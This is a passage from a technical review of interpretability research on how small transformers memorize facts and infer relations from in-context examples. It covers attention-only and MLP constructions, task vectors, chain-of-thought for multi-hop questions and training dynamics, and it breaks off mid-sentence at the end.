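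Some of this pattern would probably appear in any network that has learned only part of the table. In this task, knowing only the relation doesn't narrow down the answer, since every attribute is possible under every relation, but knowing the subject narrows 4,096 attributes to 16. That may be why even the frozen networks confuse a subject's attributes with one another far more often than chance. The comparison at equal accuracy is therefore more informative than the comparison with chance, and it still shows a large difference.

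*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) finds that training puts structure into embeddings even where storing each association separately would be just as compact and easier to find. The reason is still unclear.

Training doesn't always give similar vectors to nodes that are close in a graph. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small transformers to name a neighbor of each node in a graph, then compared distances in the graph with distances between the nodes' vectors. For chains and cycles, the correlation was only 0.04, although the transformers had memorized the graph perfectly. For a less symmetric graph with some random long-range links, it was 0.63. This doesn't contradict the stacked embeddings, because a vector can encode a node's neighbor without being close to the neighbor's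 own vector. But it is a reason not to assume that perfect recall implies any particular arrangement of the embeddings.

### Questions that chain several relations

Stacked embeddings have a drawback when a question involves more than one fact, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of Jack?" Jack's embedding contains the code for his wife, Alice, and a selector can extract it. But the code for Alice's mother is in Alice's embedding, which the network reads only if "Alice" is a token in its input.

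Ravfogel and colleagues analyze such questions with $k$ relations in a row, where every attribute is itself a subject. They give two constructions that answer in a single pass, and one that uses chain-of-thought, which means that the network writes out the intermediate answers first. Without constant factors, these require:

| | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the MLP | $k$ | $k + \log S + \log R$ | $SR$ |
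| Precomputed answers in the embeddings | $k$ | $R^k\log S + k$ | $R^k\log S$ |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | $R\log S + k$ | $R\log S$ |

If the MLPs store the facts, each layer looks up one subject-relation pair and passes the result to the next layer, so every layer needs its own copy of the lookup table. If the answers are precomputed, a subject's embedding contains the final answer to every chain of $k$ relations, and each layer discards the chains that don't match the next relation. With $R$ relations there are $R^k$ chains, so for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the embedding grows from about 200 dimensions for chains of one relation to about 3,000 for chains of two and 790,000 for chains of four.

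Chain-of-thought avoids both problems. Once the network has written "Alice", the embedding of that name is part of the input, and the next step is an ordinary one-relation question. In effect, the network uses its own output to look up another row of the table. This requires one extra generated token per relation.

The paper also proves a lower bound for answering in one pass, by counting how many different sets of facts a network can represent. Let $W$ be the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights and $D$ the number of bits in one token's embedding. If the network uses the same table for input and output, it needs

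$$W + SD + RD \ge (R-1)\log_2(S!) .$$

So if the embeddings are short, the weights must store nearly all the facts, which is close to what the MLP construction does. This part of the bound doesn't depend on $k$, so it can't show that long chains are harder.

A second part, on chain length, considers subjects whose possible chains never meet, so their answers are independent. It guarantees $S/(2R^{2k})$ such subjects, rounded down. With 16 relations and chains of two, this number is zero for fewer than 131,072 subjects, so the bound gives no information about networks like the ones in the experiments.

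Even for larger tables, if the embedding can hold the answers for one relation but not for all chains, the bound requires only about $S\log_2 S/(2R^k)$ bits in the weights, far less than either construction uses. Ravfogel and colleagues leave this middle range open, so their results show that chain-of-thought makes a small network sufficient but don't fully establish how large a network has to be without it.

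In experiments with 2,048 subjects and $d = 256$, one-layer networks with learned embeddings and chain-of-thought were almost perfect in every case, up to chains of four with 16 relations. Without chain-of-thought, accuracy fell sharply as chains got longer and the number of relations grew. With frozen embeddings, the networks failed on nearly everything except the easiest cases, even with chain-of-thought. The networks without chain-of-thought also had only one layer, while both one-pass constructions use $k$ layers, so some of their failures may come from too little depth rather than too few dimensions.

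In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the same transformer block twice, so that the second pass could use the facts that the first pass had used. The network learned 5,000 single facts about each of two separate groups of 500 entities, but was trained on two-step questions about only one group. It then correctly answered 71.1% of new two-step questions about that group and 8.3% of those about the other.

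The first pass almost always found the right intermediate entity and gave it a probability of essentially 1. But the vector it passed on had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with that entity's embedding. When Fu and colleagues replaced about half of that vector with the embedding of the entity it pointed to, accuracy in both groups rose to nearly 100% without retraining.

This resembles chain-of-thought, where the model writes the entity as a token and reads it back in. The result fits the idea that the facts about an entity are in its embedding, but it would also fit an MLP memory, since Garcia and colleagues found that such a memory can fail when its input is slightly wrong. The experiment shows that the second lookup needs a clean input, but it doesn't show where the second fact is stored.

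Pretrained language models have similar trouble. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models failed two-step questions although they knew both facts, and in which the later layers often didn't use an intermediate entity that the earlier layers had found. Storage can't be the only reason, because models also struggled when *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the facts into the prompt. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, said who else was born in the same year as each of them, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. No model reliably did better than guessing among the three years when it had to answer directly, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

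## Inferring the relation from examples with attention alone

In factual recall, the relation head attends to a token such as "country", but the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," contains no such token. Vasudeva and colleagues studied whether a transformer that has learned facts in one format can recall them from a list like this, and what has to change in its weights.

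### Facts learned in records, tested in lists

A small transformer was pretrained on records about 256 invented subjects with eight relations. Each record contains a subject, 80 filler tokens and an attribute, and no token names the relation. A Markov chain generates the filler, so each token is drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the token before it. Each relation has its own set of chains, so the model can identify the relation only from the statistics of the filler, such as which tokens tend to follow which. This crudely imitates real sentences, where phrases like "is located in" and "is made of" indicate different relations without a dedicated relation token.

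The transformer had an embedding dimension of 256 and two layers with one attention head each. Vasudeva and colleagues describe it as a GPT-2-type model. That design has an MLP after each attention layer, so the transformer was almost certainly not attention-only.

After 20,000 steps of pretraining, the model gave the right attribute when the filler was present. It mostly failed on lists of bare pairs, because it could not infer the relation. Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on lists about 128 of the subjects, with 16 examples per list. It also learned to complete lists about the other 128 subjects. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about those subjects, so the model must have retrieved what it had stored in pretraining.

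Fine-tuning also worked when its format differed from the test's. In this version, each example contained one to five filler tokens, which reveal much less about the relation than 80 do. Accuracy improved first on lists with filler and later on lists without it. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li had found that fine-tuning a model on questions about some people in a set of invented biographies let it answer questions about the rest. But their questions named the relation, so the model didn't have to infer it.

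Pretraining on more subjects, longer filler or more distinct chains made the fine-tuned model better at lists. When the filler was long enough, accuracy hardly depended on how distinct the chains were.

The failure before fine-tuning probably doesn't carry over to large language models, which often complete such lists without fine-tuning. Ordinary text contains many lists and tables, whereas the pretraining data here contained none. The experiment does show that a model can store a fact and use it in one format but not in another.

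### Task vectors

To complete a list, the model has to form an internal representation of the relation from the examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) found that language models often behave as if they compressed all the examples in a prompt into a single "task vector", which then determines what they do with the query. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tests whether a task vector has formed by extracting it from a prompt with examples and inserting it while the model processes a query without examples. If one has formed, accuracy should be close to what the examples achieve, and better than with neither the examples nor the vector.

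Vasudeva and colleagues looked for task vectors in the output of the second attention layer at the last token. They took 50 lists for each relation and measured how similar the resulting vectors were. In the fine-tuned model, vectors for the same relation formed a tight group, separate from those for other relations. The outputs of the first attention layer showed no such grouping.

They then tested whether these vectors affect the answer. Let $v_{\text{country}}$ be the average vector over lists of countries, and $v_{\text{stone}}$ the average over lists of stones. On a prompt that asks for the Parthenon's country, one replaces the second layer's attention output with

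$$(1-t)\,v_{\text{country}} + t\,v_{\text{stone}}$$

and raises $t$ from 0 to 1. In their experiments, the attribute for the original relation fell in the model's ranking and the attribute for the new relation rose.

The averages come from prompts about many different subjects, so they contain almost nothing specific to the Parthenon. The model must therefore get the subject from somewhere else, probably the residual stream, because the query subject is the last token in these prompts. The test is somewhat weaker than the criterion above because it compares ranks rather than accuracy.

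When the filler chains of different relations were more distinct in pretraining, the groups were tighter and a smaller $t$ was enough to change the answer. Since the lists contain no filler, this suggests that fine-tuning reuses codes for the relations that the model formed in pretraining, and mainly teaches it to produce those codes from example attributes.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) criticize most methods for extracting task vectors as ad hoc. They formally define a task's vector as the average hidden state on long prompts for that task, minus the average over all tasks. The steering test fits this definition because subtracting the same vector from two averages doesn't change the difference between them. Yan and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as predicting rolls of biased dice.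 When a prompt was too short to identify the task, the hidden state was a mixture of task vectors, with weights close to the probability of each task given the prompt.

In the lists of Vasudeva and colleagues, no attribute belongs to two relations, so an ideal model could identify the relation from a single example. But the grouping and the accuracy kept improving over several examples before levelling off. The trained model therefore doesn't make full use of each example, perhaps because its estimate of the relation from each one is imprecise and averaging reduces the error.

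### Changing the relation head

To explain the mechanism, Vasudeva and colleagues return to the simpler setting with one attention layer, no MLP, one-hot embeddings and dedicated relation tokens in pretraining. In this setting, a list has a separator between each subject and its attribute:

*Niagara Falls ; Canada Colosseum ; Italy Parthenon ;*

With the factual-recall weights, the model can't complete this list. The list has no relation token, and the relation head's OV matrix maps all other tokens to zero, so that head outputs zero. The subject head divides its attention equally among the three landmarks. Each attribute in the table belongs to one landmark and is missing from the other two, so every attribute, including "Greece", "Italy" and "marble", gets the same score of $-2/3$.

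Proposition 2 changes the weights so that the model answers correctly. Write $\ell_r = \sum_{a\in A_r} e_a$ for the sum of the vectors of all attributes of relation $r$. If fine-tuning has covered every attribute, the new relation head is

$$W_{KQ}^{\text{rel}} = \beta\sum_r (e_r + \ell_r)\,e_{\text{sep}}^\top, \qquad W_{OV}^{\text{rel}} = \sum_r \ell_r\,(e_r + \ell_r)^\top .$$

The KQ matrix now makes the head attend to attributes as well as relation tokens. It no longer contains the position vectors that restricted the head to the current record, because every example in the list is relevant. The new part of the OV matrix, $\ell_r\ell_r^\top$, maps any attribute of a relation to the sum of all attributes of that relation. For example, it maps both "Canada" and "Italy" to "Greece" plus "Italy" plus "Canada".

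The subject head keeps its OV matrix, which contains everything the model knows about individual landmarks. Its KQ matrix gains one position vector:

$$W_{KQ}^{\text{subj}} = \beta\Big(\sum_s e_s + q_1\Big)e_{\text{sep}}^\top .$$

Here $q_1$ is the position just before the final separator, where the query subject always is. The attention scores are now:

| Token | Relation head | Subject head |
|---|---|---|
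| Canada, Italy | $\beta$ | 0 |
| Parthenon | 0 | $2\beta$ |
| Niagara Falls, Colosseum | 0 | $\beta$ |
| the three separators | 0 | 0 |

With $\beta = 10$, the relation head gives more than 99.9% of its attention to "Canada" and "Italy", half to each. Both produce the same list of countries, so their average is that list, and each country gets 1. The subject head attends to "Parthenon" and lowers the scores of the same attributes as before, so the totals are the same as in factual recall and "Greece" has the highest score, 1. If the examples were "dolostone" and "travertine", the relation head would raise the scores of the stones and "marble" would have the highest score.

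The grammar head is unchanged and again adds background noise of 3/4 to each filler word, so "Greece" scores highest as long as $\beta$ is above about 2.9.

The new weights are meant only for lists. In the earlier prompt *Parthenon the stone of ; marble Parthenon country in a ;*, the new relation head attends equally to "stone", "marble" and "country". Two of these three tokens point to stones, so the model would output "marble" instead of "Greece". A model that handles both formats would need a way to distinguish them.

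### How examples add up

The relation head outputs an average of one term per example. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that task vectors are, in general, linear combinations of the examples in the prompt.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in pretrained models, mainly the two-billion-parameter gemma-2-2b. They let the last token attend only to one example and the query, and recorded the summed output of the heads that carry the task information. They then approximated the vector for the whole prompt as a weighted sum of these single-example vectors. The approximation had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector. When they inserted it into prompts without examples, it reproduced most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

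The construction weights every example equally in the sum, whereas the heads in gemma-2-2b attended more to recent examples on ordinary tasks. When some examples fitted several possible tasks, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones, and this preference was stronger when the examples could exchange information in earlier layers. A one-layer model has no earlier layer for this exchange, but the exchange is unnecessary as long as every attribute identifies its relation, because then no example is ambiguous.

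*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites a proof that task vectors that a model simply adds to its hidden state can implement only rank-one predictors. This is a serious restriction if the vector has to contain a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. In contextual recall, the vector only has to select the relation, because the subject head's weights already contain the mapping from landmarks to countries.

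### Two steps of fine-tuning

Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can get from the factual-recall weights to weights that work like those in Proposition 2. Their theorem leaves out the grammar head and treats the average over all possible lists, rather than a finite sample. It needs very few updates:

| Matrix | Updates | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Subject head, OV | none | nothing new |
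| Subject head, KQ | one step | to prefer the query subject's position |
| Relation head, OV | one step | to map each attribute to all attributes of its relation |
| Relation head, KQ | two steps, the first without effect | to attend to the example attributes |

The subject head starts with a third of its attention on each of the three landmarks. Moving attention to the Parthenon would raise the score of "Greece", because the other two landmarks lower it. So a gradient step on this prompt would increase attention to the Parthenon. Over all prompts, however, each subject is the query equally often, so the effects specific to individual subjects cancel. The remaining effect is to increase attention to the position before the last separator, which is the $q_1$ term in Proposition 2.

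The relation head has to learn in two stages. At first, its OV matrix maps every token in the list to zero, so where the head attends doesn't affect its output, and the gradient for its KQ matrix is zero. The OV matrix does get a gradient, which links the correct answer to every token the head attends to. The head initially attends equally to the entire list, so the example links "Greece" to "Canada" and "Italy", and also to the landmarks and the separators. Averaged over all lists of countries, these updates link each country to every country. They don't link countries to stones, because a list never contains both.

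In the second step, the OV matrix already maps example attributes to the right list. Attending more to those attributes would now raise the correct answer's score, so the KQ matrix gets a useful gradient and the head begins to attend to them.

The resulting KQ matrix differs slightly from the one in Proposition 2. It boosts both the attribute tokens and the positions where attributes occur in the list. With eight relations, 32 values per relation and five examples, the theorem's formulas give a boost for a position about 77 times as large as the boost for a token, because every list has attributes in the same positions, while any particular attribute appears in few lists. A head trained this way would find the attributes almost entirely by position. Vasudeva and colleagues say that the differences don't change how the model functions. That is true for lists in this exact format, but if each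 example contained an extra word, the head would attend to the wrong tokens.

### What makes the proof work

The theorem assumes that pretraining has produced exactly the weights of the factual-recall construction, so the hard part of the task, storing the facts, is done before fine-tuning starts. The theorem also takes $\beta$ to infinity, which turns even a tiny preference for some tokens into full attention, so a single step can be enough.

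Another important ingredient of the theorem is a projection that deletes the separator's part of the OV update. Without it, the first step would also link the separator to every attribute of every relation, because separators occur in all lists. For 32 values and five examples, this link would be about 38 times as strong as the link between two attributes of the same relation. The second step would then draw the relation head's attention towards the separators, which contain no information about the relation. Ordinary training has no such projection, although it could presumably correct the mistake in later steps.

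The query subject causes a similar problem. The first step links each fine-tuning subject to its own attributes, so the relation head could also raise "Greece" by attending to "Parthenon". By the proof's intermediate formulas, the example attributes draw more attention than the query subject only if there are more than roughly 200 fine-tuning subjects, again for 32 values and five examples. The theorem requires only many more fine-tuning subjects than values per relation, and the experiments used 128 subjects. The final formulas appear to omit this condition because they treat the query like any other subject in the list. The argument probably needs a stronger assumption than the theorem states, although more training steps might make it unnecessary.

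The theorem also assumes that a list is no longer than a pretraining record, which ensures that the relation head starts by attending equally to the whole list. The paper's experiments break this assumption, since their lists have 17 tokens and their records have 12. This is probably harmless, because the head would start by averaging the last 12 tokens, which still include four of the five example attributes.

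The last major assumption is that fine-tuning covers every attribute. If the fine-tuning lists never contained "Greece", the relation head would output only "Italy" and "Canada", and "Greece" would get 0, the same as "Italy", "Canada" and "marble". An unfamiliar attribute in one of the prompt's examples matters less, because in Proposition 2 the head attends to the other examples.

A subset of the subjects can cover every attribute value, because about eight subjects share each one. If the values are spread evenly, a random half of the subjects misses about 0.3% of the values, while a random set of 32 misses about a third. This is how fine-tuning on some subjects can help with all the others.

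### Comparison with trained heads

Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer attention-only model with three heads on this simpler task, then fine-tuned it on lists about half of the 256 subjects. It learned to complete lists about the other half.

After fine-tuning, the heads kept their roles but changed what they attended to, as the construction predicts. The subject head attended to the query subject and the relation head to the example attributes, and their outputs pointed in nearly the predicted directions. Also as predicted, the subject head's OV matrix stayed much the same, while the relation head's went from linking relation tokens with attributes to linking attributes with one another. The results were similar when the model used absolute positions, counted from the start of the prompt.

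This is good evidence for the mechanism in a model of this size, although a different random seed can give a different solution.

The researchers also tested the prediction about coverage. They fine-tuned on 32 or 64 subjects and varied how many distinct attributes those subjects had. For the same number of subjects, the model did better on subjects it hadn't seen in fine-tuning when there were more distinct attributes. When attributes were missing, a model pretrained on 256 subjects still tended to name an attribute of the right subject, but more often one of the wrong type. The construction predicts this error, because the subject head is intact and the relation head's list is incomplete.

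### What the one-layer model leaves out

In pretraining, the two-layer model has to infer the relation from the filler, which is much harder for attention alone than reading it from a dedicated token, as the one-layer model does. This is the most important of several differences between the two setups.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this problem in a two-layer transformer with MLPs. The network had to recognize which of a fixed set of Markov chains had produced a sequence and predict the next token. They found that the first attention layer attends to the previous token, so each position has information about a pair of adjacent tokens. The first MLP encodes the pair, the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the current token to make the prediction.

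The encoding of each pair has to be nonlinear. The sequences "a b a b a b a b" and "a a b b a a b b" contain the same number of each letter and differ only in their pairs. If the code for a pair is a vector for its first letter plus a vector for its second, the average over pairs depends only on how often each letter occurs (apart from small effects at the ends). A single attention layer without an MLP has the same limitation. It could still distinguish some relations if their chains use certain filler tokens more often, but it couldn't use the order of the tokens.

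Gibson and colleagues also replaced the second attention layer's output on one sequence with its output on a sequence from another chain, and the network's predictions then followed the other chain. This resembles the steering test of Vasudeva and colleagues, and it works at the same place in the network. Their two-layer model probably identifies relations in a similar way during pretraining, although they did not trace its circuit in the same detail.

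The final lookup may also work differently in the two models. The two-layer model has only one head per layer, so it can't have both a subject head and a relation head in its second layer. The last token is the query subject, and the second attention layer adds a code for the relation. The second MLP could then look up the subject and relation together, much like the MLP memory Nichani and colleagues constructed. The one-layer model can't do this because it has no MLP and leaves out the last token's own vector.

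One relation in the two-layer experiment could help distinguish these explanations. It has 256 possible values, and at most half of them can appear among the 128 fine-tuning subjects. The relation head of Proposition 2 would fail on any answer missing from fine-tuning. If the two-layer model gets such answers right, it must be using a different mechanism.

The one-layer theory also doesn't explain two of the more interesting results. The first is that fine-tuning on lists with filler transfers to lists without it. The theorem uses the same format for both, and the model in it mostly learns fixed positions. The second is the effect of more distinct chains on the task vectors, which the theory can't capture because one-hot relation tokens are all equally distinct.

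Both of their models rely on each attribute belonging to only one relation. Huang and colleagues point out that this gives the model an additional signal for ruling out wrong answers. If attributes can belong to more than one relation, the one-layer construction fails on cases like Jack and Alice, as it did in factual recall, because the total score is again a score for the subject plus a score for the examples. Adding more examples to the prompt doesn't change this.

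## Inferring the relation when facts are stored in an MLP

Huang and colleagues study relations that share their attributes, a case in which the one-layer construction fails. Their network has one attention head followed by an MLP that stores the facts.

In Huang and colleagues' task, there are $n$ subjects and $n$ attributes, and every relation matches the subjects one-to-one with the same attributes. A prompt consists of two examples, a query subject and an end marker. In *Jack, Boston. Alice, Denver. Bob,* the examples are birthplaces, but the cities alone don't reveal that. The model has to find the relation that pairs Jack with Boston and Alice with Denver, then look up Bob's attribute under that relation. Two examples are enough to identify the relation because Huang and colleagues assume that no two relations agree on more than one subject.

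### A memory that works in three directions

Given any two members of a fact, the MLP returns the third. "Jack" plus "born in" gives "Boston", "Jack" plus "Boston" gives "born in", and "Boston" plus "born in" gives "Jack". The embeddings are orthogonal, and each neuron squares its input. Every possible pair of a subject and an attribute has three neurons:

| Neuron | Responds to | Adds to the output |
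|---|---|---|
| 1 | the subject, and every relation that links the pair | the attribute |
| 2 | the subject and the attribute | every relation that links the pair |
| 3 | the attribute, and every relation that links the pair | the subject |

If the input is "Jack" plus "born in", the first neuron for Jack and Boston responds to both parts. It squares its input of 2, so "Boston" gets 4. "Denver" gets 1 from the neuron for Jack and Denver, which responds only to "Jack", and 1 from the neuron for Alice and Denver, which responds only to "born in". (The paper's proof gives such wrong answers a total of 1 instead of 2, which doesn't change the result.) Without the squaring, "Boston" and "Denver" would tie at 2.

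The MLP's width is $3n^2$, or 192 neurons for eight subjects and eight attributes. It doesn't depend on the number of relations, although the orthogonal embeddings need one more dimension for each relation. More compact memories exist, such as the one Dugan and colleagues built, but it isn't clear that they would work here, because the MLP also has to process a mixture of several tokens.

### Naming the relation, then the attribute

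The network answers in two steps, a short form of chain-of-thought. It first outputs the relation, "born in", which becomes part of the input, and then outputs the attribute, "Chicago". It chooses only among relation tokens in the first step and only among attribute tokens in the second.

The attention layer has no OV matrix that could store anything. It just adds up the token vectors with weights $v_1, \dots, v_6$, for Jack, Boston, Alice, Denver, Bob and the end marker. The second type of neuron then gives relation $r$ the score

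$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} v_i^2 + 2\sum_{r(s)=a} v_s v_a ,$$

where the second sum is over the subjects $s$ and attributes $a$ in the prompt that $r$ links. The first sum is the same for all relations, so a relation wins by linking tokens that have a lot of attention.

In the second step, the last token is "born in", and the residual connection passes it straight to the MLP, so attention only has to supply "Bob". If attention weighted all positions equally, the MLP would look up the birthplaces of all three people, and the three cities would tie. Weighting Bob's position slightly more than the others breaks the tie in favor of his birthplace.

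### Why the two examples need different weights

With three people and three cities, there are six possible one-to-one matchings. Suppose that each is a relation. These are their scores for three choices of attention weights:

| Jack, Alice, Bob | All weights 1/6 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boston, Denver, Chicago** | 0.250 | 0.500 | **0.556** |
| Denver, Boston, Chicago | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
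| Boston, Chicago, Denver | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Denver, Chicago, Boston | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.389 |
| Chicago, Boston, Denver | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.389 |
| Chicago, Denver, Boston | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.333 |

All six relations tie under uniform attention. Putting no attention on Bob or the end marker rules out the four relations that give Bob one of the two cities in the prompt, but the correct relation still ties with the one that swaps Jack's and Alice's cities.

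No MLP could break this tie. With equal weights, its input is the sum of the vectors for "Jack", "Boston", "Alice" and "Denver", which doesn't indicate which city goes with which person. The prompt *Jack, Denver. Alice, Boston. Bob,* would produce exactly the same sum.

Unequal weights put this information back. If Jack and Boston both have a weight of 1/3 and Alice and Denver both have 1/6, the MLP can match the two strong tokens with each other and the two weak ones with each other. Huang and colleagues call this pairwise attention. The correct relation beats the swapped one by

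$$2\,(v_1 - v_3)(v_2 - v_4),$$

which is zero if either the two people or the two cities have equal weights. For a given total difference between the examples, the product is largest when its two factors are equal, which is why the weights within each example become equal.

The model still needs the second example, because with weights of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, two relations fit Jack and Boston equally well. The weights in the table's last column are the best compromise, because with them the correct relation beats both of its closest competitors by the same amount, 1/18. Training also approaches these weights as the temperature $T$, which divides the scores before the softmax, goes to zero. (The paper's proof puts the smaller weight at about 0.155 instead of 1/6, because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect its conclusion.) A low temperature turns small gaps into confident predictions.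 At $T = 0.01$, a gap of 1/18 is enough to give the correct relation a probability of 99%.

### Learning the pattern

Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this pattern in the three-subject case. Attention starts uniform, and in the first stage it moves away from Bob and the end marker until it reaches the weights in the table's middle column. There it stops, and the model assigns a probability of almost one half to each of the two tied relations. These weights are a saddle point: the gradient is zero, although the loss would fall if attention favored either Jack and Boston or Alice and Denver. The start is symmetric, so gradient descent moves toward neither. The algorithm therefore adds a small random perturbation, and further gradient steps amplify whichever example it favors.

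The main theorem is that, for larger $n$, the network reaches at least 99% accuracy on all prompts after fine-tuning on a number of prompts that grows only polylogarithmically with $n$ (like a power of $\log n$). Since no two relations agree on more than one subject, there are at most $n(n-1)$ relations and fewer than $n^3$ facts, so the growth is also polylogarithmic in the number of stored facts.

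The theorem requires a temperature of at most a constant divided by $\log n$. At temperatures this low, tiny differences in attention are enough, and the weights stay close to 1/6. The network attends more to one example than to the other, but only the three-subject theorem gives exactly equal weights within each example.

The proof's constants are far too large to explain the experiments. The proof assumes that $T$ is below $1/(40\ln n)$ and that there are more than about $1/T^3$ training prompts. For $n = 8$, that means over half a million prompts, even before a further logarithmic factor, but fewer than 19,000 different prompts exist. In the experiments, eight prompts were often enough for high accuracy in the first step. The second step was perfect in every setting and with every random seed.

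Eight prompts are enough because little is left to learn. The MLP already contains all the facts and can output a relation. In the theorem, everything is frozen except 13 attention scores, one per position in each of the two steps, so what the model learns about positions applies to every subject. With three subjects, all prompts give the same gradient, so one would be enough. Huang and colleagues report that networks find the same solution when the attention scores are trained without this restriction.

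### With a pretrained MLP

The pattern also appears when the MLP is trained. Huang and colleagues pretrained the whole network to predict the third member of a fact from the other two, then froze the MLP and fine-tuned the KQ matrix. In the first step, for prompts with two or three examples, the attention weights were again about equal within each example and different across examples. In the second step, some attention went to the end marker. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network uses this marker, which carries no information, to balance the query subject against the relation.

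This makes the mechanism more credible, but the pretraining was tailored to it. A third of the training questions asked for the relation between a subject and an attribute. Ordinary text has few sentences that give a person and a city and then end with the name of the relation, though it has many that end in a birthplace.

These plots also come from settings that violate the paper's assumption. With eight subjects, two examples can distinguish at most 56 relations, but the networks had 64. If the relations are random, even an ideal model could name the right one only about 60% of the time. The plots for three examples have the same problem, since the limit is 336 relations and the networks had 512. So the pattern is somewhat more robust than the theorem requires, but its appearance in these plots doesn't mean the network solved the task.

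### The ceiling without the intermediate step

Training in this setup uses both the correct relation and the correct attribute. Huang and colleagues justify this with a lemma showing that a network that has to give the attribute immediately can't exceed one-third accuracy, whatever its KQ matrix is.

This happens because an attribute gets its score from the first type of neuron, which responds to subjects and relations. The prompt contains no relation token, so each of the three people adds the same amount to every city's score, and "Boston", "Denver" and "Chicago" always tie.

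The proof covers three subjects, all six relations, the constructed MLP and a single pass in which only the KQ matrix can change. The same calculation gives a ceiling of $1/n$ for $n$ attributes, because the MLP has a neuron for every pair of a subject and an attribute. The ceiling falls as $n$ grows, but it is specific to this frozen MLP. In the three-subject case, the answer is always the one city that isn't in the prompt, and a different MLP could learn that rule without inferring any relation. The lemma also doesn't cover a network that writes an intermediate token without being given the correct one.

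A deeper network might not need to write the relation out, because an early layer could identify it and a later one could use it. There is some evidence that pretrained models divide the work this way when the prompt names the relation. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) ran four models with roughly three to eight billion parameters on prompts such as one asking for France's capital, and replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from a prompt about the language of Japan. In the middle layers, this often made the model answer "French", so the replacement state carried the relation but not yet the country. The swap produced the other prompt's answer, "Japanese", only in later layers. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the replacement state determined the relation from about layer 10 and the country from about layer 20. This shows the order of the two steps within a single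 pass, but not how a model would infer the relation from examples.

Large models can also predict well from examples without being able to state the rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four language models 100 or 200 labeled examples of an artificial rule, enough to identify it uniquely. The models often labeled new cases accurately but stated the wrong rule, usually by including irrelevant conditions. These rules involve no stored facts, and a model may represent something internally that it can't state. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that naming the relation is generally necessary.

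### Comparison with the attention-only solution

| | Attention only (Vasudeva and colleagues) | With an MLP (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the facts are | subject head's OV matrix | MLP |
| What attention computes | a list of attributes of the right type, and a penalty for those the subject lacks | a weighted sum of token vectors |
| What reveals the relation | the type of the example attributes | which subject goes with which attribute |
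| Weights across examples | equal | unequal |
| Can relations share attributes? | no | yes |
| Supervision in fine-tuning | the attribute | the relation and the attribute |
| Passes per answer | one | two |
| What fine-tuning must cover | every attribute | no particular facts |

In Proposition 2 of Vasudeva and colleagues, the relation head ignores the example subjects. If the prompt wrongly put Niagara Falls in Italy and the Colosseum in Canada, the model would still answer "Greece" for the Parthenon, because both example answers are countries. The network with an MLP, by contrast, has to use its stored facts twice, first to find the relation that makes the examples true and then to answer the question.

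The task makes the weights unequal and a second example necessary. If the relations in Huang and colleagues' network had separate sets of attributes, only one relation could link anything in the prompt, and the network would infer it even with uniform attention. "Canada" alone would then identify the relation.

The MLP adds the ability to check a pair. A single attention layer whose attention weights depend only on position can't do this, even if it only has to name the relation. Exchanging the two cities changes the relation from "born in" to "works in", and, as in factual recall, a sum of separate scores can't capture that change. Once the relation is known, the MLP isn't needed, because the attention heads that Ravfogel and colleagues constructed can select the right attribute from a suitable embedding.

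What fine-tuning has to cover differs between the two models mostly because of their pretraining. The attention-only model's pretraining never required it to infer the relation from an attribute, whereas Huang and colleagues' MLP can do so from the start, either by construction or because they trained it to. An attention-only model pretrained to name the relation from an attribute would presumably need much less fine-tuning too.

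## Whether training finds the constructed weights

Nichani and colleagues point out that, for a single memory matrix, one step of gradient descent from zero produces exactly the constructed weights, the plain sum of outer products, if the loss is minus the total score of the correct outputs. An attention layer is harder to train because it has to learn both where to attend and what to add from there, and neither helps without the other.

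### Learning the relation before the subject

Nichani and colleagues analyze training in a simplified layer with one head and one-hot embeddings. They also remove the softmax, a simplification called linear attention. Write $W_{KQ}(z)$ for the attention score of token $z$, and $W_{OV}(a,z)$ for what $z$ adds to the score of attribute $a$ when the head attends to it. For a prompt with tokens $z_1,\dots,z_T$, the total is

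$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} W_{KQ}(z_i)\,W_{OV}(a,z_i).$$

Nichani and colleagues analyze gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over all possible prompts. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right attribute. They prove that the average loss goes to zero from a uniform starting point, so training reaches weights that answer every prompt correctly.

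Before reaching that point, the model can pass through a stage in which it uses only the relation. If there are many more subjects than relations, and enough different noise tokens, the relation weights grow first while all others stay close to zero. The model then behaves like the constructed relation head alone and favors all countries equally, whichever landmark the prompt names.

The order comes from how often each token appears. Each relation is in one prompt out of $R$, but each subject is in only one out of $S$. If the attributes of a relation are equally common, the formula above implies that the weights for one relation and one subject initially grow at the rates

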